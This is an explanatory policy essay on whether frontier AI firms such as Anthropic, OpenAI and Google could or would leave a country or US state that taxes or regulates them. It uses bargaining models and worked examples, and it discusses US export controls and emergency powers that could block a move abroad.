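# Can large technology firms be regulated, and would frontier AI firms leave if taxed or constrained?

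## The claim, and what "leaving" can mean

A frontier AI firm trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Governments have begun to write rules for these firms, and some are looking for ways to tax them. A common objection is that the firms would leave. That claim is hard to assess because people use "leave" to mean anything from moving a headquarters overseas to holding one product back for a few months.

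Most frontier AI firms are American. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google is based in Mountain View, California. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most advanced models, began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, the main suppliers of data centres, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, though its author found no good estimates for each firm. The other large group of developers is in China, where several firms release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

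Most frontier AI firms are based in the United States, which is therefore their home state. A country where they sell or operate without being based there is a host state. The Trump administration has mostly opposed new rules, and in December 2025 the president signed an order that weakened state-level AI laws (Fortune, *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026). State legislatures have continued to regulate AI. New York's RAISE Act became law that same month and requires the largest developers to write safety protocols for severe risks (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and was rewriting it by May 2026. The European Union has a general law on AI systems, the AI Act. Britain had no law on the development of frontier models when *From Turing to Tomorrow*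 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argued that it lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

### The argument in full

In its strongest form the argument has five premises.

1. Frontier AI firms are mobile. Their product is software, their most valuable staff are few and can find work in many countries, and they can rent or build computers in many places.
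2. A rule or tax in one country raises the cost of operating there and leaves the cost elsewhere unchanged.
3. A firm that can avoid the added cost by going, and would spend less on going than on staying, will go.
4. The country then loses the jobs, tax revenue, investment and access to technology that came with the firm.
5. The harm that prompted the rule continues, because the same firm or a rival builds the same systems elsewhere and their effects reach the country anyway.

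Conclusion: a country that regulates or taxes frontier AI on its own ends up poorer and no safer.

This argument is serious because it would apply to a well-designed rule as much as to a clumsy one, and it works even if nobody is bluffing. Companies already change their legal seat easily, which supports the premise that they are mobile. *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, in Inference Magazine, points out that Tesla and SpaceX have reincorporated in Texas, at a cost to Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. The article forecasts that AI will loosen firms' remaining ties, since work done by AI agents can move between data centres and work done by people mostly cannot. It also notes that headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to sell in major markets still tie firms to particular places.

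The premise about unequal cost was central to a 2024 letter that the start-up investor Y Combinator organised against SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for AI models. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the signatories argued developers might move out because companies outside California would not face the same thresholds. China is the usual example for the premise that the harm continues. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted, after a Chinese laboratory released an open-weight model, that American regulators cannot directly control such releases.

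Firms, investors and politicians all make the argument, usually without spelling it out. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies asked lawmakers to avoid restrictions on open models that would "drive innovation overseas", according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya saying a month later that foreign direct investment in the United States would "go off of a cliff" under overly restrictive rules. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, opposed Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, partly because he thought it would drive wealthy residents out. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop.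 40 billionaire tax* (2026). These three predictions are about research, capital and rich people, not about a frontier AI firm moving.

Even before any firm has done anything, governments sometimes act on the worry that firms will leave. In early 2025 British ministers held back a bill on testing AI models. The main reason was fear of a backlash from the new American administration, but one source also cited a reluctance to make Britain less attractive for AI research, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

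Critics of the argument attack different premises. Redwood Research disputes that frontier firms are free to leave, arguing that the US executive branch could, and probably would, stop one from taking its chips, money and intellectual property abroad. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, accepts that a firm could stop serving New York but doubts that it would, because the state has the third-largest economy in the country, according to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*. Abiri (2025), a law professor, disputes the premise about cost in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. He acknowledges in a note that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules, so his argument about AI is largely by analogy.

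The firms do not all take the same position on regulation. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic proposed giving the US government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue.

People often conflate the argument that firms would leave with the claim that regulation would make them less competitive. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in January 2026 that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race", as Fortune reported. That could happen without any firm leaving, if American firms slowed down and lost customers to Chinese rivals. This would be leakage, in which regulated activity shifts to other firms or places although the regulated firm has not moved. Evidence about whether firms move therefore does little to settle the competitiveness claim.

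### Location-based and market-based rules

Whether a firm gains anything by leaving depends on what triggers the rule or tax. A location-based rule or tax applies because the firm, its staff, its computers or its owners are in a place, so moving them ends the obligation. A market-based rule or tax applies to anyone who sells to customers in a place, wherever the seller is.

Current proposals for taxing AI include one tax that a firm could avoid by building its data centres elsewhere and one that it couldn't. Under one model that PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes, companies that operate data centres would pay. Under another, businesses and consumers would pay according to how much AI processing they use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of data (a word, say) that a language model handles. Suppose Ireland adopted the data-centre tax. A firm could build its next data centre in Wales,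 serve Irish customers from there and owe Ireland no tax on it. If Ireland taxed tokens instead, the tax would be the same wherever the data centre was, because the same Irish customers would use the same number of tokens. The firm could avoid the tax only by giving up those customers.

Market-based taxes are harder to write than taxes on data centers, which inspectors can locate. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, has asked how anyone would identify a single token in practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

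### Seven forms of leaving

The table lists the forms of leaving that people in this debate tend to treat as one. "Place" means a country, or a US state if the rule is a state rule.

| Form | What the place loses | What the firm or owner escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation abroad | Jobs, company and payroll taxes, direct legal hold on the firm | Location-based rules; market-based ones still apply if the firm keeps selling there |
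| Relocation between US states | The same, for the state; the country loses little | The state's location-based rules, but no federal law |
| Siting new data centres elsewhere | Construction work, local taxes, control over the machines | Rules and taxes on data centres |
| Market withdrawal | The firm's products, and any tax on their sale | Market-based rules |
| Withholding | One product or feature, or some months of its use | Market-based rules on that product |
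| Shifting profits on paper | Tax on the profits | Taxes on profit reported in the place |
| Founders changing residence | The founders' personal taxes | Taxes on residents; nothing that applies to the firm |

Redwood Research argues that a company that moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting computers from American cloud providers would still be within the US government's reach, so full independence would mean moving chips, employees, money and intellectual property together.

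Moves between states are much easier, and the reasons for them are hard to pin down. Palantir, a data-analysis company, moved its headquarters from California to Denver in 2020 and to Miami in 2026, and cited Colorado's AI law as a potential burden in securities filings, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). But the 2024 law covered companies that do business in Colorado, so moving to Miami would not by itself have exempted Palantir's Colorado business. A chamber of commerce report linked lost jobs to 98 companies that had left the state or chosen another site since 2019. That count starts five years before the AI law passed and cannot isolate the law's effect. Governor Jared Polis says that "far more" companies are arriving than leaving, and Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the law, called the relocation threats "a scare tactic".

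States give data centres tax breaks to keep them from going elsewhere. Ohio expected its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment to cost $136 million in 2026, but it cost $1.6 billion, just over 5% of the state's tax revenue, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*. Tristan Rader, a Democratic state representative, thinks the companies would have built without the exemption. He may be right, but nobody has tested this. The federal government is now threatening to tax companies that build abroad. In November 2026 President Trump said that American firms would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, though he gave no details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*.

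Opponents of New York's RAISE Act predicted three different forms of leaving. AI Alliance's *RAISE Act campaign* warned that company laboratories might have to relocate research outside the state. Separately, the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, predicted that providers of free open models would prohibit New York companies from using them, which is market withdrawal. A letter from industry groups warned only of withholding, saying that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). The three would harm New Yorkers to very different degrees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant market withdrawal when he spoke in May 2023 of ceasing to operate in the EU, a remark he reversed within days.

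A firm can leave for tax purposes by shifting its profits abroad on paper, so a treasury can lose revenue even while the firm's offices stay full. Inference Magazine reports that companies can choose fairly freely where to file their taxes, that for some years they used loopholes in Ireland, the Netherlands and some Caribbean islands, and that governments are now closing some of these loopholes by treaty.

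Founders' moves attract the most press attention. The Stanford economists Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros estimated that seven billionaires, including Google's co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, left California before Proposition 40's cut-off date of 1 January 2026 and took about $540 billion, some 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach. According to International Business Times UK's *California Voters Reject Prop 40 Billionaire Tax After Seven Moguls Fled*, Gabriel Zucman, an economist who helped to design the tax, replied that some of them, including Brin, probably still counted as California residents on that date. Google, meanwhile, kept its headquarters in Mountain View and remained subject to every rule that had applied to it while Brin lived in California. Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* reports that technology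 and corporate leaders threatened during the campaign to move their homes "and even their businesses". Moving a business is a far larger threat, and a founder can move home without doing it.

The five-premise argument runs into difficulty once the forms of leaving are separated, because it needs a single form that is easy for the firm, is expensive for the country and does nothing to reduce the harm. Relocating abroad would be expensive for the country and would take the firm outside location-based rules, but it is the hardest form to carry out. Moving profits or a founder's home is easy, but a safety rule would still apply to the firm as before. Withdrawing from the market is feasible, but the firm would lose its revenue there, and harms from local use of its product would end unless customers switched to a rival. Harms that cross borders, such as a cyberattack launched from another country,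 would remain.

### What counts as effective regulation

A rule should be judged by whether firms comply with it, whether their conduct changes as intended, and whether its cost is proportionate to its benefit. Whether firms stay is a poor measure of success, because they would also stay under a rule too weak to affect them.

Firms can comply with a rule without changing their conduct. A developer could write and file the safety protocol that the RAISE Act requires, then train its models exactly as it did before. Supporters of regulation often point out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed in 2025 to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI. Gounardes (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, a joint statement with Bores, treated this as proof that the objections to their New York bill were absurd. The agreement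 is decent evidence that large developers will accept duties of this general kind, but not that they then built or tested anything differently.

Departures count as a drawback under the third test. Losing an office or a data centre might be acceptable if the rule prevents serious harm, but not if it only generates paperwork. Other drawbacks include products that firms withhold from residents and activity that shifts to firms outside the rule. There is no formula for weighing these losses against a rule's benefits, and people who agree on every fact about a rule may still disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

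Complying with a tax means paying it, and the intended result is usually revenue. The backers of Proposition 40 expected it to raise $100 billion. Rauh and Jaros estimated closer to $30 billion after the early departures, and argued that lost income tax would leave California worse off overall. By their estimates, the tax would have failed the second and third tests even if every remaining billionaire had paid in full. Zucman's objection about residence applies directly to that conclusion, because anyone who left but was still a resident on the cut-off date would have owed the tax.

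## When a threat to leave is believable

A threat to leave is credible if the firm would be better off leaving than staying once the government had refused its demand. Many threats fail that test. Whether a particular threat passes depends on what the firm would save and lose by leaving, and officials usually have to guess at both.

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* divided people's reactions to a disappointing organisation into voice, which means complaining while remaining a member or customer, and exit, which means leaving. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) applied the distinction to governments. For a frontier AI firm that dislikes a rule, voice means lobbying, lawsuits and newspaper articles. A threat to leave is also voice, since the firm is still there, but it has little force unless officials think the firm could leave.

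Owners of wealth leaving the country became a serious problem for governments in the 17th and 18th centuries. Most wealth had been land and buildings, which can't be moved, but trade and finance created wealth in the form of money, company stock and ships. Montesquieu noted that this wealth could move from one country to another. Hirschman found it ironic that governments had promoted the commerce that made this possible, and compared the fears and hopes it raised with reactions to multinational companies in his own day. A frontier AI firm depends on both movable and immovable wealth. The firm can copy a trained model, which is a file, to another country in hours, but a data centre has to stay where it is.

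### The bargain between a firm and a government

The firm and the government each have an outside option, which is what they get if bargaining fails. The firm's is its value after leaving, minus the cost of the move. The government's is the economy without the firm, allowing for employees who stay and find other work and rivals who take over some of the business. If the two sides together do better when the firm stays, the difference is a surplus, and a dispute over a tax is largely about how to divide it.

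Suppose a hypothetical firm makes a profit of $10 billion a year and would make the same profit anywhere. Moving abroad would cost it $8 billion, and its departure would cost the country $3 billion in lost jobs and existing taxes. Staying therefore creates a combined surplus of $11 billion. The government could impose a new tax of up to $8 billion before the firm would prefer to leave. The government would also be better off paying a subsidy of up to $3 billion than losing the firm. Any deal between those limits is better for both sides than a departure. An even split of the surplus would mean a new tax of $2.5 billion, leaving each side $5.5 billion better off than if the firm had left.

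The split may be uneven. The side that can more easily wait usually does better, and so does the side that knows more about the other's limits. The firm knows roughly what moving would cost it, but the government doesn't.

### When a firm would relocate

A firm relocates if the present value of the tax or other cost it would save, meaning what those future savings are worth today, exceeds the cost of moving. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $1 every year forever is worth $10 today, so escaping a permanent tax is worth ten times the yearly bill. For the invented firm, each percentage point of tax on profits costs $0.1 billion a year, so escaping it is worth $1 billion.

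| Invented tax | Yearly bill | Value today of escaping it by moving | Cost of moving | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, 5 points | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion | Stays |
| Location-based, 8 points | $0.8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | Breaks even |
| Location-based, 10 points | $1 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | Goes |
| Market-based, 10 points | $1 billion | Nothing | $8 billion | Stays |

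Leaving to avoid the 5-point tax would cost the firm $8 billion and save it $5 billion, so a threat to leave wouldn't be credible, though it might still work. The market-based tax gives the firm no reason to move.

The break-even of 8 points depends heavily on the assumptions. If the destination had a similar tax of 3 points, the firm would save only the difference, and the break-even would rise to 11 points. If the firm expected a later government to repeal the 10-point tax after five years, escaping it would be worth only about $3.8 billion, and the firm would stay. If instead profits grew by 5% a year forever, escaping even the 5-point tax would be worth $10 billion, and the firm would leave.

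Constant profit is the least realistic of these assumptions for a frontier AI firm. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. A tax on operating profits would have cost the company little before then. Almost all the value of escaping such a tax would come from profits the company hopes to make later, so analysts with different forecasts could reasonably disagree about whether leaving would be worthwhile.

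The difficulty of moving can also change suddenly. According to Inference Magazine, a company needed the approval of all its shareholders to move its legal seat out of Delaware until 2022, when a ruling reduced the requirement to a simple majority. Moving a legal seat is much cheaper than moving laboratories, but in both cases a legal change that makes leaving easier can make a threat credible even if the tax hasn't changed.

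### Sunk costs and the obsolescing bargain

A firm's bargaining power is greatest before it has built anything. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon gave the standard account of how that power then declines, which he called the obsolescing bargain. In Eden, Lenway and Schuler's summary (*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, 2004), the first deal favours the multinational firm, but power shifts to the host government over time as the firm's assets turn into hostages. In the classic case, a government may offer generous terms to attract a mining company, but once the company has dug the mine it can't take it away, and the government can demand more.

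A threat to leave is more believable before a firm builds than after, because of sunk cost, which is money already spent that leaving would not recover. Consider a hypothetical data centre that costs $10 billion to build and would earn $12 billion over its life in today's money. A site abroad would cost the same and earn $11 billion. Before construction, the firm would accept a tax of up to $1 billion rather than choose the foreign site. Now suppose the firm has built the data centre and could recover only $4 billion by selling the equipment. If it left, it would give up $12 billion, recover $4 billion and make a $1 billion profit at the new site, so it would accept a tax of up to $7 billion. The limit has risen by $6 billion, the amount the firm can't recover.

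Firms know this in advance, so they can ask for tax guarantees before they build, or build less. American states that offer tax breaks for new data centres, as Ohio does, are bargaining when the firms are strongest. A government that later raises taxes sharply on the finished buildings may collect the money and then find that nobody wants to build there again.

Later research narrowed Vernon's claim. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It found that bargaining power explained relations between firms and governments in manufacturing, but that a shift of power to the host government was not inherent in that sector, whereas evidence suggested that it was in mining and oil. A likely reason is that a factory often depends on designs and technology that the parent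 company keeps supplying, so the government can't gain much from its power over the building.

Frontier AI probably has more in common with manufacturing than with mining in this respect. A host government that seized a data centre would get the chips but not the firm's next model, and within a few years it would need new chips to keep up. This limits how much bargaining power shifts to the government once the data centre is built. The firm also has to decide again, each time it replaces its equipment, whether to invest in the same place.

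Many frontier AI firms also rent much of their computing, so the sunk cost often falls on another company. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in hosting and computing commitments that it couldn't cancel, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) calculates that all the contracts in Anthropic's public filing could total up to $807 billion. Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice from 2027 onwards, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036.

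These enormous commitments add to Anthropic's cost of moving only if the move would force it to give up the computers it has contracted for and rent others. Otherwise, it owes the same payments whether its head office is in San Francisco or Toronto. So the contracts tie Anthropic to its suppliers' machines more than to its offices. Amazon bears the sunk cost of any data centre it built, and a new tax on the building would fall on Amazon first, though it might pass some of the tax on in later contracts.

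### When a firm would withdraw from a market

A firm withdraws from a market if complying with its rules costs more than leaving. Leaving costs the firm its profit in that market, plus any profit it loses elsewhere because rivals gain its customers. Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year in a country, after the cost of serving its customers, and a new rule would cost it $1.2 billion a year. If it left, its customers would switch to a rival, which would use the extra revenue to improve its models and take $0.3 billion of the firm's yearly profit in other countries. Leaving would therefore cost $1.3 billion a year, so the firm should stay and comply.

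Whether a firm leaves also depends on the kind of cost. A tax on sales takes a share of each sale, so it drives a firm out only if it exceeds what the firm makes on those sales. Testing a model or rewriting its safety documents costs about the same whether the country has five million people or 300 million, so a small country that imposes such a cost alone is more likely to lose the product than a large one. Small countries that share a rule, as EU members do, reduce that risk.

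Reuters, which saw a copy of Anthropic's confidential listing documents, reported that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 sales. Total revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so all other countries together brought in a little over $1.5 billion. If the US share stayed the same in the first half of 2026, foreign sales in that period were about $5.4 billion. This estimate is rough, because the company grew so fast that the share may have changed.

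On these figures, withdrawing from the American market would cost Anthropic most of its revenue, far more than any seriously proposed tax or rule would. Withdrawing from any single foreign country would cost it at most a little over a third, and usually far less, so a threat to withdraw is more believable abroad than in the United States. A threat to leave the EU falls in between. The EU also accounts for at most a little over a third of revenue, but even a tenth would be a lot for a company growing this quickly to give up.

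Anthropic's customers could also switch quickly. Many have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through cloud platforms run by Amazon and Google, both of which compete with it directly. If Anthropic withdrew its Claude AI model from a country, a customer there who bought it through Google might be able to switch to one of Google's own models without changing supplier.

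A shortage of computing power, by contrast, makes a threat to leave more believable. Anthropic lists its inability to get enough computing power among its major risks. If a firm has more customers than it can serve, it can withdraw from one country and use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere, losing little. A firm with spare capacity under contracts it can't cancel loses nearly all the revenue from the country and still pays for the chips. A threat that is credible during a shortage could therefore be empty two years later.

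Withholding one product costs a firm much less than withdrawing altogether, so it is the threat a firm is most likely to carry out, and officials should take it more seriously.

### What a government should do when it can't tell

Officials seldom know a firm's real costs, so they have to judge how likely it is to leave. For example, a firm might threaten to leave over a safety rule. Its departure would cost the country $3 billion, while dropping the rule would cost $0.5 billion in lost benefits. The expected cost of keeping the rule is $3 billion multiplied by the probability that the firm leaves, so dropping it is the better choice only if that probability is more than one-sixth, or about 17%.

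The threshold falls as the firm becomes more important. If exit would cost $10 billion, conceding would be worthwhile at any probability of exit above 5%. A firm that is important enough can therefore get its way with a threat that officials think is probably a bluff. This may partly explain why governments sometimes soften a rule before any firm has made a threat, as British ministers appear to have done in 2025. A government can also concede unnecessarily if it overestimates the cost of exit. Much of what people count as a loss would remain, such as the salaries of engineers who would stay and join another company.

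Conceding can cost the government more than the loss of the one rule. If conceding once would encourage firms to make three more demands of the same size, and the government would concede to those too, the total cost is $2 billion and the threshold rises to two-thirds.

Firms have a reason to overstate their willingness to leave. A firm whose move would cost $8 billion benefits if officials believe the figure is $4 billion, and it can make that claim with almost no effort. Actions are better evidence, especially expensive ones that would make no sense for a firm planning to stay, such as moving senior researchers or leasing a large laboratory abroad. Ordinary foreign offices are weak evidence. Anthropic has operations in Britain, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), but any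 company with a third of its sales abroad might have the same.

Warnings in securities filings are more reliable than speeches, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But companies also list almost everything that could go wrong. Risk factors fill 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. A company that names a law as a burden in its filing is therefore not announcing a plan to move.

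Repeated bluffs lose force because officials learn from them. Suppose officials think a firm is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing, and that a sincere firm would leave half the time if its demand were refused. The chance of exit is one in four, so with the figures above the government should give way. Now suppose the firm had already made the same threat in another country and stayed after being refused. The chance that it is sincere falls to one in three and the chance of exit to one in six, which is the break-even point. If the firm has stayed after two such refusals, the chance of exit is one in ten, and the government should refuse.

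Concern for reputation can also make a firm carry out a threat that would otherwise be too expensive. The invented firm would lose $3 billion by leaving over a 5-point tax. If its departure deterred five other countries from taxes that would have cost it $1 billion each, it would come out $2 billion ahead. A government can also keep a rule at a loss to discourage other firms from making similar threats.

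### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is future investment. The $8 billion moving cost discourages the firm only from moving what it has already built, since a laboratory that doesn't exist yet costs nothing to move. The invented firm would stay under a 5-point tax, but if two countries were otherwise equally attractive, it would put every new project in the one without the tax. Officials watching for a departure might not notice for years that the firm had stopped growing in their country. Countries are rarely equally attractive, so the effect is usually weaker than this. Still, a tax may do harm even when the threat to leave is a bluff.

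Moving may also gradually become easier for firms if AI agents loosen their ties to places, as an Inference Magazine article forecasts. The article predicts that firms will choose locations mainly by the supply of computing for running models, the price of electricity and how friendly the rules are. It also notes that the change could be slow, at least in science, because existing laboratories have equipment and practical know-how, and new ones are inconvenient to build. The article has no data on firms that have already moved away in this way. If the forecast is right, a tax that doesn't drive firms out today could do so later, even at the same rate.

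Founders may also care about things other than profit. After Anthropic lists its shares, a company controlled by its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Founders with that much control could take the firm out of a country for political reasons at a financial loss, or keep it there out of loyalty when leaving would be cheaper. Anthropic's founders would also have to reckon with a separate trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. An official who considered only the money could therefore wrongly dismiss such a firm's threat to leave, or wrongly believe it.

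## Whether a frontier AI firm could move abroad

Unlike the invented firm, which could move anywhere for $8 billion, a frontier AI firm in the United States might not be able to move at all. Much of what it depends on can't leave the country, and the president may have the power to stop the rest from leaving. Moving abroad here means leaving so completely that the US government no longer has power over the firm. Opening an office in London or a data centre in Finland doesn't count, since frontier firms already expand this way without leaving.

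### What would have to move

A frontier AI firm could move a data centre's chips and servers abroad, but not the building or its grid connection. Redwood Research estimates that a firm would have to move millions of chips. The chips would earn nothing in transit, and the firm would need finished buildings with power at the destination. Firms also rent many of their chips, so Anthropic, for example, would have to persuade Amazon and Google to ship theirs or find other computers to rent.

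The United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing, according to *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026) by the business consultant Dan Toma. He gives no source for the figure, and some of the computing that American companies control is in other countries. If the figure is about right, a firm trying to get out of the US government's reach would be competing for the remaining quarter, part of which is in China.

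Electricity supply is even harder to move than chips. A power contract usually serves a particular site, so a firm that left would have to resell the power or keep paying for it while it looked for a new supply. Toma puts the American share of the world's data-centre electricity use at almost half. Building a new supply abroad also takes time and local consent. A developer has proposed a data centre in rural Queensland with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that 595 public submissions opposed the project or asked for a delay, while two clearly supported it. The developer conceded that many of the objections, including those about power and water, were reasonable.

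Individual researchers can move abroad if they can get visas, but moving most of a laboratory at once is much harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters within 50 miles of one another, so a researcher who doesn't want to emigrate can join a rival without moving house. A firm that announced a move to Toronto would probably lose many of its best people to competitors within weeks. It would do better to expand a laboratory it already has abroad, as Google could in London, and let the American one shrink.

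Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest thing to move. But they are of little use without chips to run them on, and they would be out of date within a year or so, so the firm would also need to be able to train a successor.

A firm that moved abroad could keep its American investors, because American funds can buy shares in foreign companies and foreign companies can list on American stock exchanges. It would lose them only if the US government made it illegal to fund the firm. It would then struggle to replace them, because private investment in AI is nearly ten times as large in the United States as in the EU, by Toma's figures. The firm could also use a foreign bank, such as a Canadian one, unless the US government imposed sanctions on it. Nearly every large bank does business in the United States and would drop a sanctioned customer.

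### The argument that the president would block a departure

Redwood Research's argument starts from those dependencies. The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover advanced AI chips. Under these rules, taking a chip out of the country counts as exporting it, even if the company keeps ownership. The president can change which items need a licence without Congress's approval. The government could therefore forbid a firm to ship its own chips to its own building in Canada.

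The president's other tool is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can freeze assets and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Moving abroad would almost certainly involve such transactions, since the firm would have to lease buildings, pay foreign suppliers and put money in foreign banks. The act could therefore stop even a firm that left all its chips behind. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order under the act faces up to 20 years in prison.

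Redwood Research also argues that a firm couldn't leave secretly. A move would involve hundreds or thousands of employees, and smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand. The cloud companies, banks, shippers and advisers that helped would be breaking the law too. If the founders abandoned their American assets and started again abroad, the government could press chip manufacturers not to supply them by threatening the manufacturers' own access to American equipment and software.

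The rest of the argument is a political forecast that public outcry and alarmed security officials would push any president to act if a frontier firm announced it was leaving. The essay compares such a departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It cites the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which described AI dominance as a national security imperative, and the government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. It also notes that blocking a departure is legally much easier than nationalising a firm, which would need Congress.

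If the argument is right, an American frontier firm can't credibly threaten to leave the country, however large the tax. But the president holds these powers, so a Congress that taxed AI over a veto would rely on the same president to keep the firms from leaving. State governments can't use the powers, and the powers don't stop a firm from withdrawing its products from a foreign market. The argument therefore helps the federal government when the president supports the rule or wants the firm to stay regardless.

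### Whether the government controls model weights

Redwood Research states that moving a firm's intellectual property out of the country would be illegal, but the law is less clear for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added advanced weights to the list of controlled items. Before the May 2025 compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The department formally repealed the rule in November 2026, and no entry on the standing list of controlled items has replaced it.

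The US government has shown that it doesn't need a standing list to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

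The government said it was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that officials thought could help hackers. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and that other companies' public models could do the same things. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's (2026) timeline.

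The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Its legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has exported it. Commerce itself had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it.

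That objection is much weaker for a firm that is leaving. A firm moving abroad would send the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export controls because they are the actual technology. The June letter also covered sending or taking the models out of the United States. So copying a model to a server in Toronto may be legal today, but Commerce could quickly make it illegal by letter.

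This power has two gaps. A letter can't retrieve copies already abroad, and a firm that serves customers from foreign data centres may have copies there. The regulations also exempt widely distributed software, so a firm could probably put a model beyond export control by publishing it. But every competitor would then have the model too, which would defeat the purpose of moving.

Controls on weights could also drive people away. Rozenshtein notes that they would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and argues that over time they would make it very hard for American firms to get foreign talent. If the government barred a foreign researcher from her own employer's model, she would have a good reason to take a job in London.

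### The limits of the emergency powers act

The act has an exemption that could cover weights. The president can't use the act to regulate the export of "any information or informational materials", whatever their format, under the text in *International Emergency Economic Powers*, a compilation by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. The examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Weights are information in a digital file, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its outputs arguably qualify. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument when it sued the government over the June order.

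The counterargument is that the exemption protects speech. A Justice Department regulation, eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, limits the term to "expressive material". That definition belongs to a separate programme on transfers of sensitive data, but a court might well apply the same limit here and find that a file of numbers nobody reads is not expressive. The exemption also excludes materials controlled under certain export laws, but Congress repealed the main one in 2018, so it is unclear how far this exclusion still reaches.

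Redwood Research's argument still holds even if the firm wins this point. The exemption doesn't protect chips, bank transfers or shares. The export regulations rest on a different statute without that exemption, so the government could use those regulations to control the weights and the emergency act to control the money.

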